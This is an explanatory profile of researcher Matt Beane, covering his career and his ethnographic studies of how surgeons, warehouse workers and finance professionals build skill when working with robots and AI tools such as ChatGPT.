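# Matt Beane: his career and research on work, robots and skill

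## Who is Matt Beane, and how did he come to study work with robots?

Matt Beane studies how people build skill in jobs they do alongside robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He is an associate professor of technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), and a digital fellow, a kind of outside affiliate, at two research centres on the digital economy, one at Stanford and one at MIT. He wrote *The Skill Code* (2024), a book for general readers on how experts pass skill to novices, and is co-founder and chief executive of Tacitly, which makes a product called SkillBench. He was still working at both the university and the company in July 2026, when he told Korte (2026) in an interview, *The cost of moving fast*, that he was talking with the leaders of four to six organizations a week about AI.

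Beane is an associate professor at UC Santa Barbara, according to his department's page, which includes papers from 2025 and is the most reliable source for his rank. Other accounts differ, mostly because many of them are old. An older College of Engineering profile, UC Santa Barbara's *Matt Beane*, and his CV list him as an assistant professor, while IT Revolution's *Dr. Matt Beane*, an author page from a publisher of books for software managers, lists both ranks. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Skill Code* (2024), a notice of his book from June of that year, still lists him as an assistant professor, so he was probably promoted later.

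### The field and its terms

Beane belongs to a branch of social science that studies work and organizations. Most of its scholars are in business schools and sociology departments, and they ask how people in firms, hospitals and public agencies divide up tasks, learn their jobs, hold on to authority and take up new tools. Some of them use surveys or company records. Beane's main method is ethnography, which involves observing people directly in their own setting over a long period, usually along with interviewing them. For the study that made his name, *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing surgical training at five sites and then interviewed surgeons at 13 more hospitals. Ethnographers can see what people do, including things those people would leave out of a questionnaire, but they cover a small number of sites, which gives them a weak basis for saying how common anything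 is.

Much of Beane's early fieldwork took place in hospitals, and a few hospital terms recur throughout his writing. A resident is a qualified doctor still in specialist training, and in his studies nearly always a surgeon in training. An attending is the senior surgeon responsible for the operation and for supervising the residents. In robotic surgery, a surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments that a robot's arms hold inside the patient. The robot Beane watched most was the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. It has four arms and a console about 15 feet from the patient, according to The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*. A telepresence robot is a remotely driven machine with a camera and a screen, through which a distant person, such as a doctor at home at night, sees and talks to the people near the robot.

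Surgery suited Beane's interests because a surgical robot lets one expert do the work alone at a console. An open operation mostly takes two people, so the attending surgeon needs the resident, as Beane explained in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020).

### From consulting to MIT

Beane traces his interest in how people learn a trade to his childhood. His father was a general contractor, and MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill* describes Beane as a boy following his father around building sites and watching tradespeople teach their apprentices. Beane earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Bowdoin College in Maine in 1997, and he says in an author's note for AbeBooks' *Matt Beane* that he also studied jazz performance at the Berklee School of Music in Boston.

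Beane worked from 2002 to 2010 for Roger Schwarz & Associates, a small firm in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that sold training, coaching and facilitation to organizations wanting to change how their people dealt with one another. He gives his titles as principal associate and head of sales and marketing, and describes long interventions in which he studied the norms of client groups and tried to improve them. He therefore came to research with eight years' experience of observing groups at work as an outsider. Near the end of his doctorate, he still introduced himself on Robohub, a robotics news site, as someone with a background in "group dynamics and organizational change".

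Beane left consulting in 2010 to study at MIT. He told Thinkers50 (2021), a company that ranks management thinkers, that he did so because he expected to see changes in technology and work that "would make a mockery of what had come before". He told MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that he found the place extraordinarily hard and had to learn new ways of thinking and writing. He earned a master's degree in management research there in 2014 and a PhD in management in July 2017, with a major in information technology and a minor in organization studies. Doctoral students in the information technology group don't have to build computer systems, and Beane studied what people in organizations do with them.

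Beane did fieldwork in hospitals for both his master's degree and his doctorate. For his master's thesis, he studied night rounds by telepresence robot in an intensive care unit, work reported in *What difference does a robot make?* (Beane and Orlikowski, 2014). For his doctorate, he compared robotic with traditional surgery over two and a half years. *Operating in the shadows* presents that research and builds its argument around "productive deviance", his term for breaches of norms or policy that people tolerate because they produce better results.

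During these years Beane joined two communities that seldom meet, robotics researchers and field researchers around Boston. UC Santa Barbara says he was selected as a Human-Robot Interaction Pioneer in 2012. The Pioneers workshop brings promising students together at the main annual conference on how people and robots interact. Beane's CV dates the invitation to 2011 and lists him as chairing a panel at the workshop in 2012, so the honour may belong to the earlier year. From 2012 he also helped organize the Boston field researchers' yearly conference.

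### The dissertation committee

Wanda Orlikowski, Kate Kellogg and John Van Maanen, all professors at MIT Sloan, supervised Beane's doctoral thesis. Orlikowski chaired the committee and had also advised his master's thesis. How much each of them shaped the doctoral thesis can only be inferred, but their work fits closely with his.

Orlikowski is among the most cited scholars of technology in organizations. Since the early 1990s she has argued that a technology's effect on a workplace depends on how people use it from day to day, so the same software can remake one office and leave another much as it was. A student could learn from her to ask what changes in the work itself when a machine arrives, and to compare the same task with and without the machine, as both of Beane's theses do.

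Kellogg is an ethnographer who had already studied surgeons. For her book *Challenging Operations* (2011), she followed surgical residents and their seniors as hospitals introduced limits on residents' working hours. She found that the limits took hold only where reformers had somewhere to organize out of sight of those defending the old system. She could offer Beane, who was about to spend years in operating rooms, practical knowledge of the setting and a warning that official policy is a poor guide to what surgeons do.

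Van Maanen became known in the 1970s for his fieldwork among American police officers, for which he went through a police academy, and for his research on how newcomers learn the ways of an organization. His *Tales of the Field* (1988), about how ethnographers write up what they observe, is standard reading for students of ethnography. Police recruits who learn from veterans that the job differs from the manual resemble the residents Beane studied.

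### Work for robot companies

While a doctoral student, Beane worked for companies that made the kind of machine he was studying. In 2014 he was a design consultant and field researcher for InTouch Health, a maker of hospital telepresence robots in Santa Barbara. The company wanted to know how hospital workers might react to mobile, partly self-driving robots that could carry out surveillance, and his report covered pilot tests at three West Coast hospitals. From 2014 to 2015 he led five researchers on a six-month ethnographic project for iRobot, best known for its robot vacuum cleaners. They observed people and a telepresence robot in an elder care facility to help the company judge whether there was a market, and Beane delivered the findings to the chief executive. His publication list has no paper on the elder care project.

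Beane had a much larger role at Humatics from 2015 to June 2017. Humatics sells a positioning system for places where satellite navigation works badly, such as factories, ports and tunnels. Its radio beacons reach up to 500 metres and locate a vehicle or tool to within about two centimetres, so mobile robots can move around people without following a fixed track. As Chief Human-Robot Interaction Officer, Beane helped raise $3 million in seed money and another $18 million, looked for customers, and ran a one-year project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on capturing the knowledge a robotic copilot would need to work in different aircraft. He is one of five inventors on a patent for the positioning technology.

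Whether Beane was a founder depends on how the word is used. *An interdisciplinary approach to accelerating human-machine collaboration*, an MIT News article, traces the company to David Mindell, an MIT professor of both the history of engineering and aeronautics. Mindell joined up with the intellectual property strategist Gary Cohen in 2014 and built a prototype with the radar engineer Greg Charvat early in 2015. That account does not mention Beane. His own phrase, "founding executive", fits well enough, since he joined at the start but others had conceived the company.

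The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Matt Beane* describes Beane's time at Humatics as a two-year hiatus from his doctorate. The break cannot have been complete, because he spoke to a meeting of New England urologists in 2016 about how robotic surgery was affecting residents, and he received his PhD a month after his job at Humatics ended.

### Santa Barbara, and the two fellowships

The move to California took about a year. In January 2018 Beane's first journal article on surgical training appeared online. When Beane (2018) retold it for a medical website in *Young surgeons are learning robotic surgery in the shadows*, the author line called him a project scientist, a title the University of California gives to researchers on a particular project who are not professors. He accepted UCSB's offer of a faculty post that same January and joined the faculty in July, so he held the research appointment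 before he became a professor. Beane is a social scientist, but his department, Technology Management, is part of the College of Engineering.

His fellowships are affiliations, not second jobs. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy studies how people and businesses work and prosper as digital technology changes. It has research scientists at MIT Sloan and, according to its *About Us* page, digital fellows "across the globe". Most of the fellows on its *Digital Fellows* page are professors at other universities, among them Michigan, Fordham and Boston University, and a few work outside academia. Beane's tie to the initiative began at a lower grade. He was a "research affiliate" in the biography that MIT Technology Review used for a 2020 event, and a digital fellow by 2021.

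Stanford's Digital Economy Lab does similar research on how AI and other digital technologies affect jobs, firms and the wider economy. The lab says its supporters include the National Science Foundation, private foundations, and companies such as the payroll firm ADP and the software maker Autodesk.

The two fellowships are probably not fully independent of each other, because the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has directed both centres and worked with Beane. Brynjolfsson co-founded the MIT initiative and directed it before he left for Stanford in 2020, where he now directs the lab, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Erik Brynjolfsson*. Sinan Aral, a professor at MIT Sloan, had taken over the MIT initiative by 2021. Beane and Brynjolfsson wrote a 2020 article on working with robots after the pandemic, and Beane's CV lists another joint project on what robots can do and what that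 means for occupations.

### Honours

In the summer of 2020, Beane received the honour that counts most among scholars. The communication and information systems division of the Academy of Management, the main professional association for management researchers, gave *Shadow Learning* its award for the best paper published in 2019, the year of the print edition. A jury of specialists in Beane's subject chose the winner. He called the award "a huge professional honor" and said that many of the papers he had valued most as a doctoral student came from the division.

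Thinkers50 put Beane on its Radar list in January 2021. Each year the company picks 30 people to watch from those its founders have come across and those nominated by visitors to its website. Its entry on Beane cites his TED talk and magazine articles but none of his journal papers. He told UC Santa Barbara's *On The Radar* that he might shift his research priorities if the listing brought new feedback from industry. Later that year Thinkers50 also shortlisted him for its Digital Thinking Award, and MIT Sloan (2021) counted him and Aral among three nominees with ties to the school.

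## How does he do fieldwork, and what did his doctoral studies find?

In both of his studies as a doctoral student, Beane watched people do the same job with and without a robot and interviewed them about it.

### Night rounds by robot

Beane and Orlikowski published the first study in *Organization Science* in 2015. They studied an intensive care unit for patients recovering from surgery, where staff struggled to coordinate because they often judged the same very sick patient differently. The unit was almost certainly at Lahey Clinic in Burlington, Massachusetts. Lahey Clinic's registry entry for a trial of night rounds there, *The Role of Off-shift Robotic Telerounding Between Physicians and Nurses*, includes plans for an MIT doctoral student to do fieldwork alongside the trial, and Beane co-authored the trial's results.

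The attending worked on the unit from about 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. and was on call by phone overnight. By long-standing custom, the attending also phoned the resident at least once every evening to go through the patients, according to *The role of off shift robotic telerounding between physicians and nurses*, Veeva's copy of the trial's registration. The alternative was to make these rounds by telepresence robot. The student was to shadow attendings and nurses unobtrusively and interview each of them twice, at the start and the end.

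In the thesis version, Beane and Orlikowski found that using a robot to put the attending "in the room" cleared up some ambiguities and made others worse, although earlier research suggested that meeting face to face should reduce misunderstandings. In the journal article, they concluded that rounds by robot intensified coordination for better and for worse, and affected how people worked together afterwards. Whether the robot helped or hurt depended on how far from the bedside people had done their preparatory work. One possible explanation is that a resident who has just examined the patients can build on what the attending sees through the camera, while one who has prepared from records at a desk may find that the picture on the screen contradicts the report.

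The trial found little difference between the robot and the telephone. In *Does Robotic Telerounding Enhance Nurse-Physician Collaboration Satisfaction About Care Decisions?*, Bettinelli, Lei and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned a physician to use one or the other and collected 214 survey forms from 20 nurses over a year. The median collaboration score was 51.3 with the robot and 50.5 with the telephone, a difference that could easily be chance. Such an average can hide good and bad nights that cancel out, which is a reason to have an observer on the ward. But the trial neither confirms nor refutes Beane and Orlikowski's finding, because the nurses rated their satisfaction with how decisions were made, which isn't quite what Beane and Orlikowski were studying.

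### From the ward to the operating room

The surgery project began on one of those night shifts. By Beane's account, at about two in the morning in 2012, a critical care nurse who knew he studied robots offered to show him another one. She took him down the hall to an empty operating room, where he saw a huge four-armed machine against the wall and, in a corner, a console with a viewer, hand controls and foot pedals. The console looked to him like a giant video game controller, and he thought that learning to operate with it must be very different from learning with a scalpel at the patient's side. Within a week, before he had watched a robotic operation, he drafted a dissertation proposal asking how people learned each kind of surgery.

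### How the surgery study worked

At the five hospitals where he compared open and robotic surgery, Beane saw 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total. At the 13 others, he interviewed senior surgeons and trainees they considered high-performing or average. Kieslich, Jardine and colleagues put the number of interviews at 62 in their 2026 review, *Intraoperative Teaching in Robotic-Assisted Surgery*.

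Some of Beane's popular accounts overstate how much he observed. In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, published in Harvard Business Review, Beane (2020) described two years of watching surgeons and residents at 18 hospitals. He watched them at five and only conducted interviews at the other 13. The account in The Conversation mentions "hundreds" of procedures, but his research paper reports 94, which is the better figure to use.

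He concentrated on urology and the da Vinci robot. In Robohub's *Beyond safety* (2015), he explained that he wanted to find best practice, and urologists had by far the longest experience with the most widely used machine. Their experience makes the poor training he found more striking, since departments newer to the robot were presumably no better at teaching it. His focus on urology also means that his findings may not carry over to other specialties.

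Beane watched both open and robotic surgery, which helped him avoid blaming the robot for problems that all surgical trainees had. For example, hospitals had cut residents' working weeks from about 120 hours to 80, so residents were getting less practice at everything. But he found that the usual way of learning still worked well in open surgery, so the shorter week alone could not explain residents' trouble learning robotic surgery.

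Beane also describes his interview study as blinded, which normally means that the interviewer doesn't know which group a person belongs to. An interviewer who knew he was talking to a star might press for clever tricks and then hear only excuses from everyone else. Including average trainees made it possible to rule out habits they shared with the stars as explanations for why the stars did better. Neither precaution helps if the surgeons sorted the trainees badly. They relied on their own opinion rather than a test of skill, and an attending who liked a resident might both rate them highly and hand over the controls more often.

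### Why residents got so little practice

In open surgery, the attending surgeon needs the resident's hands, so residents learn by taking part. They watch, then take on the easier steps and move to harder ones, a progression surgeons call "see one, do one, teach one". In robotic surgery, the attending controls the robot's arms from a console, including the one that holds tissue out of the way. The resident either works at the bedside, suctioning smoke and fluid from the patient, or sits at a second console and watches.

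An attending can still hand the controls to a resident, but has good reasons not to. Beane saw an expert remove possibly cancerous lymph nodes in ten minutes and, on another day, a resident struggle for forty minutes to do the same. When residents did get a turn, attendings "helicopter taught": they commented constantly in front of the whole team and kept taking back control by tapping a screen. A resident who falters in open surgery usually keeps working in some way, but one resident told Beane that losing control at the console left you "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

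Beane illustrates the difference with a senior resident he calls Kristen. She leads much of an open prostate operation, with the attending's hands beside hers. Six months later she assists at a robotic one that takes four hours, and she will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of it, about 6 percent.

Kristen's 15 minutes is an illustration, not a measured average. Robohub published Beane's broader estimate that residents at his sites spent ten to twenty times less time operating in robotic surgery. The two figures are only roughly consistent. Ten times 15 minutes is two and a half hours, which a resident could well spend operating in an open case. Twenty times is five hours, longer than the operation, so the higher figure makes sense only if many residents got much less than 15 minutes.

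Intuitive, the robot's maker, had introduced the second console partly so that an attending could pass control to a trainee, much as in a driving school car. Beane saw no notable increase in trainees' practice at hospitals that had one. But Kieslich and colleagues describe a study of 126 hysterectomies in which trainees spent significantly longer in control, and did more of the steps, when there were two consoles. A second console can evidently help, but only if attendings choose to share the operation.

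### Shadow learning

A minority of residents became good robotic surgeons anyway. Beane found that they relied on three practices, all of which went against the norms of surgical training and some of which broke hospital policy.

He calls one of them premature specialization. These residents began concentrating on robotics in medical school or earlier, and looked for research projects and mentors that would get them near a robot. They gave up general medical training, and sometimes their personal lives, to do it. If a surgeon nicks a vein during a robotic operation, the team may have to pull the robot away, cut the patient open and make the repair by hand. In *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Beane wrote that his data strongly suggested early specialists would be badly prepared for such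 emergencies. He inferred this from how they had trained and did not report a count of failed repairs.

Abstract rehearsal meant practising on simulators and studying videos, in a profession that valued learning on real patients. One resident said he had watched a one-hour recording perhaps 200 times. The simulator software often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening, when the operating room was empty. Neither method taught them much about recovering from mistakes. Surgeons tended to publish recordings of operations that went well, and some senior surgeons thought the simulators left out too many of the ways one error leads to another.

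Rehearsal helped residents partly because it made them look capable to the attending. One resident told a newcomer that attendings would pass her over unless she put in simulator hours first. The newcomer put in the hours, looked competent on the console, and got to operate.

In undersupervised struggle, residents operated near the limit of their ability with little expert help, although policy called for close supervision. Some worked under star surgeons who were officially in charge of several operations at once and came in only for the hardest parts. Others went on rotation to places with less robotic experience. Urology residents from elite programmes seemed so competent there that the attendings let them operate and even asked their advice. Those attendings were also less able to spot poor work. Surgeons at middle-tier hospitals were under less pressure to finish quickly, so a slow trainee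 was easier to accept. The residents were often tense and nervous, and Beane thinks they learned because they struggled.

The three practices reinforced one another, which helps explain why so few residents succeeded. A resident who specialized early had more time for the simulator, looked better at the console, got more time on it and so improved further. Console time was limited, so the others fell behind. Success also took luck, such as a rotation to the right hospital. Residents used these practices out of view, so those who were struggling had little chance to copy them, and most didn't have spare time to do so anyway. Programmes had added robotic surgery to the curriculum without making enough room to learn both methods, and Beane says many residents ended up mastering neither.

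All the residents could legally perform robotic surgery when they finished their residencies. One senior surgeon told Beane that graduates of top programmes "can't do it" because they had only watched. The few who succeeded had become very specialized, but most of them were heading for jobs that called for general skills. Beane concluded that the profession was producing too few expert robotic surgeons to meet demand.

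### Productive deviance

In his dissertation, Beane treats shadow learning as one case of productive deviance, tolerated rule-breaking that gets better results. In a historical chapter, he argues that surgeons have relied on productive deviance to introduce new technology since the early 1800s. He thinks it matters most in the first ten to twenty years of a major technical change. Another chapter describes teams that got good results from a badly maintained robot. The idea of productive deviance has a precedent in the sociologist Robert Merton's argument, made almost a century ago, that people turn to deviance when legitimate means no longer achieve a goal they value.

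Shadow learning fits the idea of productive deviance a little awkwardly. It produced capable surgeons, and no one punished or forbade it. But those surgeons gained partly at the expense of other residents, and they operated on patients with less supervision. Whether the deviance was productive depends on whose results one counts. Tolerating it probably also made the failure of official training easier to ignore, because every programme could point to a few graduates who had learned.

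### What the method can show, and whether later studies agree

Beane could watch an attending surgeon take the controls back from a resident, ask both why, and see what the resident did next. This is good evidence of how residents lost practice, but he could not tell from five hospitals how common the problem was or show whether patients did worse. The effect on patients still seems unsettled, as Kieslich and colleagues found no study that linked teaching during robotic operations to surgeons' skill or to better results for patients.

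Their review included only 16 studies from some 10,000 references. They rated Beane's "moderate" in quality because he doesn't discuss how his background and presence might have affected what he saw. This is a fair criticism, since an ethnographer is effectively the measuring instrument. But the rating shouldn't carry much weight, because they gave a "high" to another study with identical answers on their checklist.

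Researchers can now use the robot's records to measure residents' share of an operation. In *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026) analysed 59 lung operations at Ohio State University, all with two consoles. Senior trainees accounted for 23 percent of the time the instruments were in use and 15 percent of the distance the robot's arms travelled. Junior trainees accounted for 2 percent of the time and almost none of the distance, so they did even less than Kristen. Half of the senior trainees were visitors from another specialty, which may have lowered the senior figures.

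Trainees in Britain and Ireland describe something similar. Jesani, Hundle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 junior doctors in heart and chest surgery for *Robotic thoracic surgery training in the UK and Republic of Ireland*. The median respondent had assisted at the bedside in 20 robotic cases and had performed none, even in part, though a minority had performed many. Ten of the 58 whose departments did robotic chest surgery said a second console was available but never used.

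Other programmes let residents do far more. Yoder, Elson and colleagues (2024) checked the console logs for 66 operations at a community programme in Cincinnati for *Residents underestimate their robotic performance*, and found that the resident typically did between 51 and 75 percent of the case. The resident was a senior in nearly all of these operations, and the most common operation was hernia repair, which is relatively simple. A larger study of 420 general surgery cases, which Kieslich and colleagues summarize, falls in between, with 27 percent for junior residents and 42 percent for seniors. The highest figure is from *Robotic training in transplant surgery fellowship*, which reports that nine transplant fellows operated from the console in 91 percent of 692 cases. Fellows are further along in their training than residents, and these fellows had a dedicated assistant in almost every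 case, so they weren't needed at the bedside.

These studies support Beane's claim that the console allows an attending to leave the trainee out, and that many attendings do. How often this happens varies enormously with the operation, the trainee's seniority and the programme. Beane's figure of a ten- to twenty-fold loss of practice may well be right for his sites, but it is a poor estimate for robotic surgery as a whole.

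The robot is also not the only reason residents do less. Guo and colleagues cite research on US veterans' hospitals finding that general surgery trainees' independence had fallen by up to 75 percent over two decades. *Trends in Urology Resident Surgical Autonomy* (2025) found a slower decline among senior urology residents between 2010 and 2021, based on their own case logs. Beane's comparison with open surgery shows that the robot led residents to do less at the hospitals he studied, but it can't show how much of the national decline is due to robots.

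Official training has begun to change since his fieldwork. Stanford Medicine's *General Surgery Premieres New Robotic Surgery Curriculum* (2025) announced a programme that sets out what residents must do before they sit at the console. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review of gallbladder surgery, found evidence that trainees in structured programmes can take part without causing more complications. It also reported concern that time on the robot may hold back their other surgical skills, much as Beane had warned. The trainees at Ohio State had to pass a 13-part simulator course and assist at ten operations before they could use the console, yet even the senior trainees did less than a quarter of the operating.

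## What has he studied since joining UC Santa Barbara, and with whom?

Since joining UC Santa Barbara, Beane has published two major field studies, both at least partly about surgery, which he also studied for his doctorate. His fieldwork in warehouses has not yet led to a journal article. He has also worked with computer scientists on tools and tests for skilled work, including a study of finance professionals who used ChatGPT.

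### Two surgical robots at one hospital

Beane's dissertation included a chapter on surgical teams that coped with a badly maintained robot. *Resourcing a Technological Portfolio* (Beane, 2023) explains how a hospital ends up with such a robot. A top-tier hospital he calls Fairtown let the older of its two robots decline for years while its results stayed satisfactory.

When Fairtown bought its second robot, the hospital wanted to build up its capacity for surgery, so it gave the new machine the best infrastructure available. It also prioritized assigning inexperienced people to the new robot so that they would become skilled by using it. The early results were good, so the hospital also gave the newer robot the best maintenance and the more complex operations. Without anyone intending it, the older robot became harder and harder to use.

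The more experienced surgeons and staff developed workarounds for the older robot and mastered them. They also fell into what Beane calls a "venting cycle" with management, in which expressing frustration about the robot seems to have replaced fixing it. The workarounds and the venting reduced concern about the robot, and for years the hospital met its goals for growth, new capabilities and patient care.

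In his dissertation, Beane showed quantitatively that patients did just as well on the degraded robot. He credited the staff's "compensatory work", which he described as often invisible and undervalued. But the comparison was between different staff and patients as well as different robots. Fairtown sent its more complex cases to the newer robot and left experienced people to cope with the older one, and both practices would make the older robot's results look better.

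This arrangement put the experienced staff under stress, although Beane found that it made them more resilient. It also led the hospital to explore fewer changes that could have helped it, probably partly because the staff were succeeding. A manager who looked only at patient outcomes would have seen no reason to spend money on the older robot, since the staff were making up for its faults.

Beane tried several explanations of this material before he published it. He spoke at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015 about "legacy" robots, and at a 2018 conference about the deviant practices that staff needed to get results from a degraded one. In his dissertation, he mainly argued that emotion is part of how people coordinate work with poor equipment. By 2023 he was writing about how organizations divide scarce resources between old and new technology. His account of what happened at the hospital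 therefore deserves more confidence than any one theory of why it happened. He also can't tell from a single hospital how often this happens, though many organizations run old and new equipment side by side.

### Senior people who learn through juniors

At Fairtown, inexperienced people had priority on the new machine. New technology poses a different problem for senior people whose expertise lies in older methods. Beane and Callen Anthony, a researcher at New York University's Stern School of Business, studied this problem in *Inverted Apprenticeship* (2024) by comparing ethnographic studies of urological surgery and investment banking.

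People usually expect the most senior person to be the best at the work. A new technology can make that untrue, and senior people then have to learn it or risk their position. But a senior surgeon who signs up for a beginners' course is admitting that they lack expertise everyone assumes comes with the job. Senior people also have little time for courses, because they are busy solving complex problems with the old methods and teaching juniors, and they are past the career stage set aside for training.

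Beane and Anthony found that senior people got around this by learning through their work with juniors, which the researchers call inverted apprenticeship. The seniors changed how they worked with juniors and set up situations in which they could struggle with the technology themselves. This let them gain practical experience without looking like students again.

Seniors did this in four ways, which Beane and Anthony call seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. Judging by the names, these mean asking juniors for what they know, delaying, using juniors' abilities, and challenging them. All four let seniors keep or improve their position, but the seniors ended up with very different amounts of practical skill, and some kept their authority over work done with a technology they had not learned well.

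Most of the four also undermined the learning of the most junior people, who were supposed to gain expertise from their seniors. In surgery, one likely reason is that an attending who is still getting used to the robot has an extra reason to keep the controls. The surgical half of the study may well come from the same period of fieldwork, because the grants that paid for *Inverted Apprenticeship* date from 2014 and 2015, when Beane was a doctoral student.

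Surgeons and bankers do very different work, so a pattern found in both is unlikely to be specific to robots. But senior surgeons and senior bankers both have a great deal of power over what their juniors do all day, and can rearrange it to suit themselves. People with less power over their juniors might not manage an inverted apprenticeship at all.

Kate Kellogg had helped supervise Beane's thesis. In *Moving Violations* (2021), she, Myers and colleagues followed medical assistants and patient-service representatives for 20 months as they learned to use new digital technology at five primary care sites. Experienced staff had trained newcomers well in established tasks but had no expertise in the new tools. Managers therefore chose newer staff as trainers, judging them to be quick learners who cared less about the traditional hierarchy.

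Staff at three of the sites resisted together and did not want to learn from people they saw as beneath them. At the other two, managers rotated the job of trainer, so anyone who learned the tools could expect a turn at teaching them. Staff there welcomed the training because it was a way out of the lower-status group. Five sites is a small sample, but it let Kellogg and colleagues compare staff who were learning the same kind of thing under different rules.

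The two studies differ mainly in who arranged the learning. The surgeons and bankers arranged it themselves, in ways that protected their own standing but usually hurt the juniors. In primary care, managers arranged it openly, and experienced staff then felt that they had lost standing. Rotation solved that problem for medical assistants, but it would be hard to copy in an operating room because an attending is responsible for the patient and can't easily swap places with a resident for a month. To protect residents' practice while attendings learn, a hospital would probably need to give the attendings training time outside the residents' cases.

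### Robots in storage, and layers of change

Beane also studied a telepresence robot that seemed to have failed. *In Storage, Yet on Display* (2020) draws on several years of ethnography at a teaching hospital that had acquired such robots. Beane argued that people also value robots as signals, meaning costly, visible commitments that can help secure resources they want. Researchers and engineers had mostly asked whether a robot made people more productive. A hospital could, for example, use an expensive robot to show that it was serious about new technology, even if hardly anyone drove it.

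He found that a robot's value as a signal can greatly outweigh its practical usefulness and can even work against it. If he is right, the hours a robot is in use will sometimes be a poor guide to why an organization bought or keeps it. But almost any idle machine can be explained as a signal after the fact, so the argument is most convincing where an observer can show that someone gained something by having the robot.

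Beane wrote a theoretical article on "pace layering" with Paul Leonardi, a colleague in his department. The writer Stewart Brand popularized the idea that the parts of a society change at different speeds. Fashion and commerce change quickly, which allows experiments, while law and culture change slowly, which preserves what has worked. Beane and Leonardi used pace layering as a metaphor for organizing with intelligent technologies, and proposed thinking about the future of work by first working out how organizations will change. Surgical training is a good example of layers changing at different speeds, because hospitals bought robots much faster than they changed how they trained surgeons. The metaphor can help identify where problems might arise, but it doesn't predict how fast any particular layer will change. According to UC Santa Barbara, the article appeared online in 2022 and in a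 2025 issue of the *Journal of Management Studies*.

### Warehouses

Beane's warehouse research studies people in entry-level jobs, who have no profession to organize their training. He was presenting it by 2022, when he briefed the US Department of Labor on warehouse automation. In 2023, at a conference on the economics of robots, he spoke about how workers develop specialized skill in "deskilled" jobs, which employers have simplified until they need little skill.

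None of this work had appeared in a journal by 2024. Beane then listed one paper as under review, "Solve and Be Seen", which is about how entry-level workers build skill while warehouses bring in robots that use AI. He was preparing another, "Engineering Skill", about a company he calls JointBot, where robots and the skills of workers without professional training developed together. Neither is among the publications on his department's page, which runs to 2025.

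Their titles point to a more hopeful result than the one from surgery. At least some workers in simplified jobs seem to have gained skills that helped their careers, and "be seen" suggests it mattered whether anyone noticed them solving problems. This would be valuable evidence, because most of his published findings are about highly educated people in prestigious jobs. But it also matters how many workers gained such skills and what happened to the others, which readers can't judge until he publishes the studies.

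Beane's 2024 working paper with M. Hartmann, "Haunted Adoption", is about how experts can get an organization to adopt a technology without strong support from managers. His project with Erik Brynjolfsson on what robots can do also involves the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Tom Mitchell and Daniela Rus. In 2024 the team was still checking that its measuring instrument worked.

### Tools and data for skilled work

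Beane's most frequent technical collaborator is Juho Kim, a computer scientist at KAIST, a South Korean research university, and his co-founder at Tacitly. With three others, they wrote a 2023 conference paper on Surch, a tool that lets people search surgical videos by the structure of an operation and compare how different recordings proceed. Beane knew from his doctoral study how much some residents relied on such recordings. He had also written a 2021 article with urologists on using video to improve surgical technique.

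FinQA, from the same year, is less related to his own research. It is a dataset for testing whether programs can answer questions that require calculations with financial data. Beane was the eighth of eleven authors, so he probably had a supporting role. But finance became the setting for a much larger project on how people work with AI.

### Finance professionals and ChatGPT

In 2025 Beane and his co-authors released "Evaluations at Work". In March 2026 they reworked the analysis and retitled the paper *Precision Proactivity*. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how 34 finance professionals used ChatGPT on a long, realistic task. Brandon Lepine, the first author, works at UC Santa Barbara and has experience in finance. Juho Kim is a co-author, and Beane is the last author.

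The participants had to value a struggling tyre manufacturer that was considering a merger. The researchers invented the company and its accounts, so neither could have been in the model's training data. They recruited people with two to five years' experience through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and gave them up to ten hours, over one or more sittings. Each person handed in a valuation report and a full record of their conversation with ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

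Lepine and colleagues divided the job into 116 subtasks, from collecting data to drafting the report, and had about 90 finance professionals correct the breakdown. Seven graders with an average of almost 17 years' experience then scored the reports subtask by subtask. The team looked for graders who had supervised others, because senior people in finance routinely check their juniors' work. In one respect this is a better test than a set of exam questions, because it shows where in a long job the AI helped and where it got in the way.

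The researchers also estimated how much mental effort the conversation required. They separated intrinsic load, the difficulty of the subtask itself, from extraneous load, the avoidable effort of dealing with badly organized or irrelevant information. Extraneous load was high when ChatGPT's answers strayed from what the person was working on. For example, someone might ask how to project a company's cash flows and get advice on choosing similar companies to compare it with, which is a different part of the valuation.

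People who used more of ChatGPT's material in their reports tended to get better scores. In the 2025 analysis, a subtask that came up in the conversation had 1.66 times the odds of a higher quality rating. But the gain from using more material varied widely between people, and some seem to have done slightly worse.

The 2026 analysis covers 1,178 combinations of a participant and a subtask. Extraneous load had the strongest link with poor work, about three times as strong as the link for intrinsic load. That link was also somewhat stronger than the one between using ChatGPT's material and good work. Less experienced people gained more from the material and lost more from the clutter. But when the conversation became cluttered, the more experienced people turned to ChatGPT's material more, perhaps because they could tell which parts to keep.

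The behaviour most closely tied to worse work was ChatGPT switching to a subtask that the user had not raised. Lepine and colleagues recommend that a system stay on the current subtask by default and offer other topics as options. In their conclusion, they also list two other behaviours as harmful: drifting into loosely related ideas and leaving out things the user had asked for. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion, where they report no independent link between either behaviour and quality, so the advice about switching has better support.

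Clutter also tended to last. People and ChatGPT mostly stayed as disorganized as they had been, and neither did much to reduce the other's clutter. A disorganized prompt was followed by a slightly more disorganized answer, but a disorganized answer did not reliably make the next prompt worse.

The study can't show that switching caused the poor work. A difficult subtask might both confuse the user and lead the model to bring in other topics. The researchers tried to account for difficulty but estimated it imperfectly, and they inferred mental effort from transcripts without asking participants how hard they found the work. They also suggest that clutter might keep novices from developing the understanding they need to rely less on AI. This suggestion is the closest to Beane's other research, but the study measured the quality of one report, not what anyone learned by writing it.

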